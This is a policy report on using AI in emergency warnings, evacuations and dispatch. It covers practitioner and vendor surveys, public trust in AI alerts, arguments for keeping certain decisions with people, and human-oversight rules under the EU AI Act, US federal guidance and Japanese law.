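*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 American governments, nonprofits, intergovernmental bodies and universities. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held them between December 2025 and March 2026. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns most often named public information and warning among their most critical functions. One said an agency that can't warn its citizens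 correctly will always fail.

Participants in later workshops came up with 40 possible uses for AI. They were keenest on predictions to support decisions and summaries of incoming information. For warnings, they wanted software to draft, shorten and translate messages, and one city was building dispatch software to send notifications automatically once a person had approved them. Several people wanted software to compare the situation with the agency's plans and point out when it was time to act. In one proposed use, software would check people's actions against set criteria, the reverse of the usual arrangement in which people check the software.

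None of the 40 uses gives software the authority to order an evacuation. That doesn't prove officials would refuse to delegate the decision, because Aspen Digital asked about critical functions, persistent problems, promising uses and barriers to adoption, but not about which decisions people should keep. Participants may have left out evacuation orders because they opposed automating them, or because the idea never occurred to them. They were also in an initiative that exists to promote AI in emergency management, so they may be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues elsewhere.

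The closest thing to an answer on which decisions people should keep is the principle that AI should augment human judgement while public officials stay accountable for the decisions. Greenberg and Anderson give the example of a jurisdiction where a language model assesses plans against set criteria and an experienced planner checks its work.

Many agencies have no such planner available. Greenberg and Anderson cite a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory study that found more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. Requiring a person to approve every alert doesn't ensure that anyone is awake to do it, as Kerr County's unanswered phone calls showed. Some participants also worried that less experienced staff would miss a language model's errors.

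### What companies sell

*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, a companion study from the research organisation RAND (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), used almost entirely public information to identify 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. In products for alerts and evacuations, AI mostly detects hazards, forecasts how they will spread, drafts messages and plans routes. Sending alerts, ordering evacuations and moving people remain "largely rules-based or human-driven".

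Companies therefore divide the work much as the workshop participants did. This is weak evidence that the division is right, since companies may be avoiding liability or building what officials will buy. Jensen and colleagues didn't test how well any product works, and they say research is still needed on whether language models can effectively support emergency management tasks.

About 78% of the products stop working without a continuous internet connection, and only 10% work fully offline. In a disaster that cuts the connection, officials would keep their authority but lose the advice they had come to rely on. Buyers may not be giving this risk enough weight. When Aspen Digital asked experts how they would choose a product, they mentioned performance most often of 14 criteria. The risk of error or misuse ranked 11th, and reliability, which includes whether the agency could carry on if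 the technology failed, ranked 12th.

Jensen and colleagues cite 2025 surveys in which only 11% of local offices and 11% of state offices had AI in house. In one of these surveys, 79% of state agencies wanted AI or machine learning that they weren't yet using. These figures measure access and demand, but an office that wants help with grant applications may not want to let software send alerts.

### Whether the public trusts AI alerts

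An alert helps only if the public acts on it, so the public's trust matters as well as that of officials. People may feel differently about AI detecting the danger, writing the message, and sending it without approval.

The closest evidence on AI-written alerts comes from news. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even if it was true or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling the headline false, and it arose because people assumed that AI had written the whole headline without supervision. A county that uses AI to draft alerts might therefore lose less trust if it says that an official checked the text. But the effect on alerts might be much smaller, because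 doubting a flood warning, unlike doubting a headline, could be fatal.

The best evidence on who should decide to send alerts is Google's own survey, in which people responded favourably to its automatic earthquake alerts. But Google asked whether the alerts were helpful, not whether a person should have approved them.

Surveys of general attitudes to AI add little, because someone who dislikes AI may still run uphill when a warning sounds on their phone at night. Greenberg and Anderson cite Pew Research Center findings that 62% of American adults interact with AI at least several times a week, and that many are more concerned than excited about it. A town could test whether people respond differently to warnings issued by software. In an evacuation drill, it could send everyone the same message, tell a random half that software had issued it, and count how many from each half reached the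 assembly point.

### What the academies recommend

Unlike the surveys, SAPEA's review gives reasons for keeping certain decisions with people. An eight-member working group completed it in under six months at the request of the European Commission's emergency response centre. The group started from psychologist Paul Fitts's 1951 comparison of what humans and machines each do better, which later researchers extended to cover AI. The group's main judgements follow.

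| Task | AI's strengths | People's strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and forecasting | Processing satellite, sensor and weather data; finding patterns in frequent hazards | Interpreting anomalies; collecting informal reports and local knowledge |
| Assessing damage and need | Classifying damage in images; combining standardised data | Judging whether a source is credible; noticing when an assessment is out of date |
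| Supporting decisions | Comparing scenarios; allocating resources under many constraints | Understanding institutions and politics; weighing values |

Some of these tasks have no correct answer for scoring either people or AI systems. SAPEA describes a comparison of two methods for ranking districts of Burkina Faso by social vulnerability. Both used the same data, yet many of the most vulnerable districts under one method were among the least vulnerable under the other, so whoever chooses the method partly decides who gets help first. No instrument can show which ranking is right, the way a river gauge can show which of two flood forecasts was better.

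SAPEA would keep AI out of four areas: moral trade-offs, decisions that depend on local context, crises for which there are no training data, and building trust. However, the review's preface lists the view that AI must support humans as one of the group's "deliberate positioning choices". Because the review began with a commitment to human judgement, only the reasons it gives support its conclusion.

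The academies of the G20 countries took a similar position in a joint statement on 10 November 2026. The statement is meant for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Managing natural disasters through international cooperation* (2026), a release from Germany's national academy, Leopoldina. *G20 urged to look at advanced tech to strengthen disaster resilience* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the academies want technology to enhance human expertise, not replace it. They also call for human oversight, local validation, continuous evaluation and accountability, and for systems that work through power and internet failures. Most of the products in the RAND study could not do so.

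The academies' leaders sign these statements, which are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the National Academies' *Joint Science Academies Statements on Global Issues*. The G20 statement is good evidence that scientific bodies agree on the general principle. Neither Leopoldina's nor Gibson's summary of it specifies which decisions a person must make, or what should happen if nobody makes them in time.

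### Competence

The simplest reason to keep a decision with people is that they would make it better. SAPEA gives this reason for decisions that depend on local context and for crises without training data. But whether people decide better varies by task and can change over time. Less than a year after SAPEA's review, AI ensembles were forecasting record-breaking heat better than the leading physics-based ensemble.

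SAPEA also saw signs of progress on rare events, citing the cyclone experiments by Sun and colleagues. This slightly overstates the progress, because the model still needed examples of similar storms from another ocean.

People's competence needs testing too. The Swedish dispatchers would have chosen the right patient more often if they had always followed the model, and many residents of the Ahr valley judged the 2021 flood by the much smaller one of 2016. If competence were the only consideration, an agency should give software any decision it makes better than people do in realistic tests, and take the decision back when conditions fall outside those tested.

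Local knowledge gives people a longer-lasting advantage, but it is mainly a reason to listen to them, since residents could report what they see to software that then makes the decision. But much local knowledge is never recorded. An officer may know that farmers in one valley won't leave without their animals, but may not think to write it down until somebody proposes an evacuation. Software can use such knowledge only if its designers anticipated the need for it or if it can prompt people for the right information at the time.

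### Accountability and meaningful human control

Some person or organisation has to answer for what a program does, but that doesn't require a person to approve each action. No official had approved Japan's false magnitude 9.9 earthquake alert, yet the Japan Meteorological Agency apologised, investigated and corrected the faults.

Requiring human approval can make accountability worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how a human operator can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A duty officer who has ten seconds to approve an evacuation, and cannot see why the software recommends it, could be blamed if the order is wrong, while the people who chose the software and the time limit may escape scrutiny.

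Philosophers have tried to specify what more than a signature would be needed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

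A flood siren that sounds automatically could meet both conditions. Its purpose is to get people uphill before the water arrives, so to meet the first condition it should sound when the river threatens them and stay silent when a log hits the gauge. It would meet the second if an engineer who knows the gauge's weaknesses accepts responsibility for the threshold. A siren that sounds only after an officer clicks "approve" on a probability that nobody can explain may meet neither condition.

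This is a good reply to the idea that a human in the loop is always safer, but its conditions are hard to meet. Tracking requires the siren to respond to the facts that matter, and its designers may not have foreseen all of them. If a bridge on the evacuation route has collapsed, a siren that responds only to the river level will send people towards it. Someone with the power to stop or change the message would restore some of the control that the design lacks.

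### Legitimacy and the moral limit

Suppose a swollen river threatens a town, and opening a gate would divert the water onto farmland, where it would certainly flood 200 homes. If the gate stays closed, there is a 10% chance that the river will flood 5,000 homes in the town, so the expected number is 500. A program that minimises the expected number would open the gate. The families on the farmland could accept every figure and still ask who had the right to sacrifice their homes.

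SAPEA's moral argument is mostly about cases like this. SAPEA points out that many values are hard to express in software, that AI can't take part in the democratic debate through which people settle such conflicts, and that it is questionable whether AI has a mandate for decisions with such large effects. Better forecasts don't answer these objections, since even certainty that the town would flood would not give the program a mandate.

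When people can foresee a conflict, though, a trigger agreed in advance may be more legitimate than an official's hurried decision. An engineer who opens the gate at 3 a.m. hasn't consulted the farmers either. A council could hold that debate months earlier, agree on compensation, and let the gate open automatically at a chosen probability. Someone with a mandate still needs to settle conflicts that nobody foresaw.

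Public attitudes matter because people may resist a decision they consider illegitimate. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and the military. People disliked letting machines make moral decisions even when the outcome was good, and limiting the machine to advice was one of the more promising ways to reduce the dislike. These findings are evidence of what people will accept, not what they should accept, and acceptance can change as people get used to a technology.

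SAPEA borrows an idea from self-driving cars to mark where software should stop. A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers intend it to drive itself, such as dry motorways in daylight. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) proposed adding a moral limit, so that a system operates only where it can do the job and ought to. For example, a city could decide that a program ought not to direct pumps towards the streets with the most expensive houses, even if it were able to.

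A system can cross the moral limit without any change in its software. A dispatch program with ten free ambulances and six calls only has to find the quickest routes, but if there are thirty calls, it is deciding who waits, and some of those people may die. This limit is much easier to detect than an unfamiliar storm, because the program can count the ambulances. An ambulance service could set a rule in advance that, as soon as calls outnumber vehicles, either brings in a senior official or applies priorities that doctors and the public have already debated.

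SAPEA also warns that officials who routinely leave hard choices to software may lose the ability to make them, which it calls moral deskilling. The colonoscopy study supports this only indirectly, because it found a possible loss of skill at spotting things. If the concern is right, an official who takes over only when ambulances run out will have had little practice at the hardest part of the job.

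### A person who can reframe the problem

When a plan is failing, someone may need to ask whether it addresses the right problem. SAPEA calls this interpretive flexibility, and in December 2025 considered it beyond AI's capabilities. It cites Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who studied how people make sense of confusing events.

Weick's best-known case is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana in August 1949. A grass fire was racing uphill towards 16 firefighters, who ran for the ridge. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, realised they would not reach it. He stopped, lit the grass in front of him and lay down in the burnt patch, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. He called to his men to join him, but none did. Thirteen of them died, and Dodge survived.

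Dodge found a solution in seconds that his crew had never been taught, which is the best argument for keeping a person who can act outside the plan. But the other firefighters faced the same fire and didn't think of it, so having people present doesn't guarantee that one of them will find a solution. Dodge's formal authority also didn't persuade the crew, who hardly knew him. This supports SAPEA's point about trust, which people build by working together long before an emergency.

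SAPEA's claim that AI can't do this is based on theory rather than tests of current models. A general-purpose language model can already suggest several explanations for a strange gauge reading, including some a tired hydrologist might miss. How well it would do during a real disaster is unknown. Even if it did well, people would still be useful as long as they and the software overlooked different things.

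The need to reframe a problem justifies giving a person the authority to override the plan and to act when the software has raised no alarm. That person also needs to be informed enough to notice when the plan no longer fits. The need to reframe is too rare to justify making someone approve every routine alert.

### When deciding takes too long

Each reason for keeping a decision with people has to be weighed against the time they take to decide. Waiting is also a moral choice, and the people at risk bear its consequences, as they did in Valencia while officials discussed the draft alert.

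Moral difficulty is often a reason to leave a decision to a person even when urgency is a reason to automate it, but agencies can sometimes separate the urgent part from the morally difficult part. During a flash flood, an automatic message telling people to go upstairs does not sacrifice anyone for others, so there is little reason to delay it for a moral judgement. Moving intensive-care patients out of a hospital may kill some of them, so a doctor should decide, even if that takes half an hour. Sending the message automatically gives the doctor that time. Separating the two parts is harder when the urgent action itself causes the harm, as with the gate above the farmland. In such cases, the people affected need to settle the rule beforehand.

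SAPEA acknowledges that there appears to be no evidence yet on the right level of control for each crisis task, which is a serious gap. The closest studies come from simulated nuclear and industrial plants and from the American weather testbed. The two ambulance trials compared advice with no advice, but did not test whether dispatchers did better by approving the software's choices or by vetoing them. An ambulance service could test that on low-priority calls, where a mistake would do the least harm. Little of the result would apply to a flood, but it would provide some evidence on a choice that agencies now make on principle.

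## Legal rules on human oversight of emergency systems

The law limits how far an agency can hand decisions to software, however well the software performs. A few recent rules require human oversight of certain uses of AI. Much older rules name the officials who may warn the public or order an evacuation, and they apply no matter what tools those officials use.

### Which emergency systems the EU regulates

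The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, decides which go first, or triages emergency patients. Annex III does not list general early-warning and risk-prediction tools.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would exclude software that models wildfire spread or monitors seismic activity from point 5(d), unless it is intended to decide when or where to send crews. They would classify software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition as high-risk, even if it only assists the call-taker. A tool like the Copenhagen cardiac-arrest model would therefore be covered, although dispatchers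 could ignore its alerts.

Adding a human approval step doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A developer can claim an exemption if the software only does preparatory work, but not if it profiles individuals. It is hard to tell which work counts as preparatory. In the Commission's examples, a wildfire system that gives a clear recommendation on where to send staff is high-risk. A system that interprets fire or flood risk to help position crews in advance is exempt, because analysts and a commander assess and confirm the priorities. The same risk map could therefore be exempt on its own but high-risk if it came with a suggested number of fire engines.

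Annex III also covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. One example in the Commission's draft is software that uses live water levels to manage locks for road traffic when there is a risk of flooding. Such software is high-risk under the draft only if a member state has formally identified its operator as critical and the software directly protects the infrastructure itself. A siren that protects a town's residents would therefore probably not qualify as high-risk.

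That second condition may not last, because two months after the draft appeared, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and redefined a safety component. The new definition covers components whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, and doesn't mention the integrity of infrastructure. The final guidelines will have to take this change into account.

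The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. A missile-warning system that only the armed forces use would be exempt. It would lose the exemption if a civil protection agency also used it to direct rescue crews in floods, because its purpose would no longer be exclusively military.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to this must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

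- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

SAPEA reads the article as ruling out fully autonomous decisions in high-risk uses. That is correct if "fully autonomous" means that nobody can step in, but the article does not rule out systems that act before anyone has approved the action. Suppose a program sends an ambulance as soon as it classifies a call, while a dispatcher watches and can recall the vehicle. This arrangement could comply because the dispatcher can override and reverse the decision. The same program could not comply if it ran overnight with nobody in the control room.

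The last paragraph of the article supports this narrower reading. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it forbids any action until at least two competent people have separately confirmed the match, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The legislators could have required approval before action for other uses too, but they did not.

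SAPEA's reading is more persuasive when an action can't be undone. A dispatcher can recall an ambulance, but if the only boat has gone to the wrong street, the people waiting elsewhere have already lost that time. A right to reverse the decision then helps little unless someone can use it before the boat leaves. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow a regulator or court to require prior approval in such cases, but also to accept weaker oversight.

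EU data protection law also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect them. Automatically putting one caller's rescue behind another's could well be such a decision, so SAPEA's conclusion may be more accurate for dispatch than Article 14 alone would suggest.

### When the European rules take effect

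None of the Act's high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems in August 2026, but the European Union's amendment postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the uses in Annex III, including emergency dispatch |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use when the duties began |

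An emergency service that installs dispatch software in 2027, before the December date, could therefore run it for almost three years before having to comply, unless the software's design changes significantly.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which tell developers in detail how to meet the Act's general requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

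The amendment also weakened a duty that already applies. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but the law states that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The EU AI Act normally requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before use. Under Article 46, however, a civil protection authority facing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life may put a system into service first and request authorisation during or after its use. If the regulator refuses, the authority must stop using the system immediately and discard the results. An agency could therefore try new software in an unprecedented flood, when its training data is least likely to be relevant.

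### The United States

American rules on AI in government come mainly from the White House. In April 2025, its Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions in dams and emergency services is presumed to be high-impact. As in Europe, an official's involvement doesn't by itself exempt a use from the category.

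Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such systems. The practices require agencies to test each system before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum applies to the National Weather Service but not to the counties and cities that order evacuations and answer most emergency calls.

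State AI laws have mostly dealt with decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Apparently no state law specifically requires human oversight of AI in emergency services. In 2025, California's legislature considered a bill, SB 833, that would have required human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, including emergency services, but it did not become law that year.

#### Authority to warn and to evacuate

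Federal law makes the Weather Service responsible for issuing storm and flood warnings. Other public bodies can send alerts to phones through a national system run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), but a company can't do so on its own authority, even if it has an excellent flood model. Before using the system, a public body must sign an agreement with FEMA, complete training, and get its state's approval for the kinds of alert it will send.

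These rules control which organisation sends an alert, but don't require a person to approve each alert. ShakeAlert's earthquake warnings go out through the same system without anyone approving them.

Federal rules also limit how uncertain a threat can be for an "imminent threat" phone alert. The sender must classify the danger as observed or likely, and "likely" means a probability above 50%. The cost-loss rule often gives a far lower threshold. In the earlier example, acting at once was the best choice whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeded 9.5%. A county facing a 15% chance of a deadly flood could not send this alert if it classified the threat honestly, though it could still use sirens, local radio or officers at the door. The rule reduces false alarms on a channel that people can turn off, but it also excludes some worthwhile warnings.

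State law governs evacuation, and the details vary. In Texas, a county judge or mayor can order an evacuation and authorise reasonable force against people who stay. In California, police officers and sheriffs' deputies can close an area threatened by a flood or fire. Such laws give these powers to particular officeholders, so software can recommend an evacuation but can't order one. It is less clear whether a mayor could sign an order in advance that took effect when a river reached a certain level. A state that wanted such triggers would do well to authorise them explicitly, to avoid disputes about an order's validity during a flood.

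### Japan and international guidance

Japan's Meteorological Service Act makes the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) responsible for public warnings about weather, floods, tsunamis and earthquakes, and forbids others from issuing them, with limited exceptions. These warnings have included earthquake early warnings since 2007. The public broadcaster, NHK, must broadcast JMA's warnings immediately. The law does not require an official to approve each warning, so JMA can let software send earthquake warnings and still be responsible for them.

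Under Japan's Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act, municipal mayors issue evacuation instructions. If a disaster leaves a municipality unable to function, the prefecture's governor must take over that task. This safeguard is useful, but it would not necessarily help in a case like Kerr County's, where the officials were merely away or asleep.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, encourages countries to treat their national weather service as the single authoritative voice on severe weather. It also maintains an international register of the bodies each country has authorised to issue alerts. This helps phone companies and app developers distinguish official warnings from unofficial ones, such as the one a private laboratory in Chengdu sent in August 2026. Under the WMO's guidance, each country decides whether a person must approve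 an alert.

### One flood model, three uses

Suppose a company sells a model that predicts floodwater depth on every street six hours ahead. The legal rules that apply to the model depend on how the buyer uses the forecast.

| Use | EU AI Act | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a forecaster the likely depths | Not high-risk | The Weather Service must decide whether the use is high-impact |
| Ranks calls from people who need rescue | High-risk | No federal AI duties for a county call centre |
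| Sends phone alerts without approval | Apparently not high-risk | Only an authorised body may send them, for an observed or likely threat |

In the first case, the European agency has few duties under the Act beyond helping its staff understand AI. An American forecaster who relied heavily on the model would probably be making a high-impact use of it, because warnings affect people's safety.

In the second case, there are 40 callers and six boats, and the model ranks callers by the predicted depth of water on their street, deepest first. From December 2027, its European developer will have to manage its risks, document how it works, check its accuracy, design it for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. The emergency service will have to assign trained people with the authority to override it, monitor how it performs, keep its logs for at least six months, and assess its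 effects on fundamental rights before using it. If the model only supplied a depth map for a commander who set the priorities, the developer might be able to claim the exemption for preparatory work.

The buyer can also take on the developer's duties by accident. If the service bought the model for forecasting and later used it to rank calls, the Act would treat the service as the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer would normally have to share documentation and known failure modes with the service. Under the 2026 amendment, however, the developer has no such duty if it clearly stated that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A duty officer who started using the model to rank calls during a flood could therefore leave a small agency with obligations designed for a software company.

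The third case involves the least human control but apparently brings fewer duties under the AI Act than the second. An alert directs the public, not the emergency services, so it doesn't fit point 5(d). The Commission's draft has a heading for "rapid alert systems", but its only example is the wildfire system that dispatches crews. The conclusion would change if the same software also used its alerts to send out boats, because the Commission treats connected components with a joint purpose as a single system.

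There is a reasonable case for regulating call ranking more strictly than automatic alerts, since ranking puts some people behind others and they may never find out, while a false alert is visible to everyone. But a missed alert can be just as hard to notice beforehand, and it can affect a whole town. Legislators who want to regulate automatic alerts could add them to Annex III without requiring approval for each alert. The developer would then have to test and document the system, and somebody would have to monitor it.

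In the meantime, national law governs the alert. EU telecommunications law requires phone companies to transmit public warnings but lets each country decide who issues them. In Spain, a regional government would still have to decide whether to give the model access to ES-Alert.

### A person able to use the power

An oversight rule can require an agency to appoint someone, but it can't ensure that person will notice a mistake in time. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, stresses that oversight depends on the overseer's training, authority and judgement about when to question the system. Article 26 of the AI Act requires training and authority, along with "necessary support", but sets no minimum number of staff or minimum time for a decision.

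Keeping one post filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A rule like Article 26 would require an agency with a single employee to find more staff, share an overseer with its neighbours, or stop using the software at night. Stopping at night might leave residents less protected than using the software with imperfect supervision.

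Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to interpret the system's output, but not that she have independent evidence to check it against. Without such evidence, she can see that the model predicts two metres of water but can't tell whether the prediction is right. Being aware of automation bias doesn't solve this, since she can know that she tends to trust the machine too much and still not know when to distrust it.

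Even the power to stop the system may be of little use. A train can stop safely, but stopping a flood-warning system leaves it silent, its most dangerous state if the river is rising. A safe state for such a system would have to include another way of warning people, such as a simple trigger on the gauge or a duty officer who takes over.

Inspectors may find documentation the easiest thing to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checklist items, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. It warns that such checklists may fall short of the Act's aim of reducing risk. An agency could pass both checks even if nobody had ever pressed the button during a drill.

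Drills that replay a past flood would test oversight better than training records do. An inspector could insert a plausible error into the forecast and count how many overseers corrected it in time. If only two of ten did so, the agency would need to change its oversight, even if its training records were complete. The standards that European bodies are still writing could require such drills before the dispatch rules take effect in December 2027.
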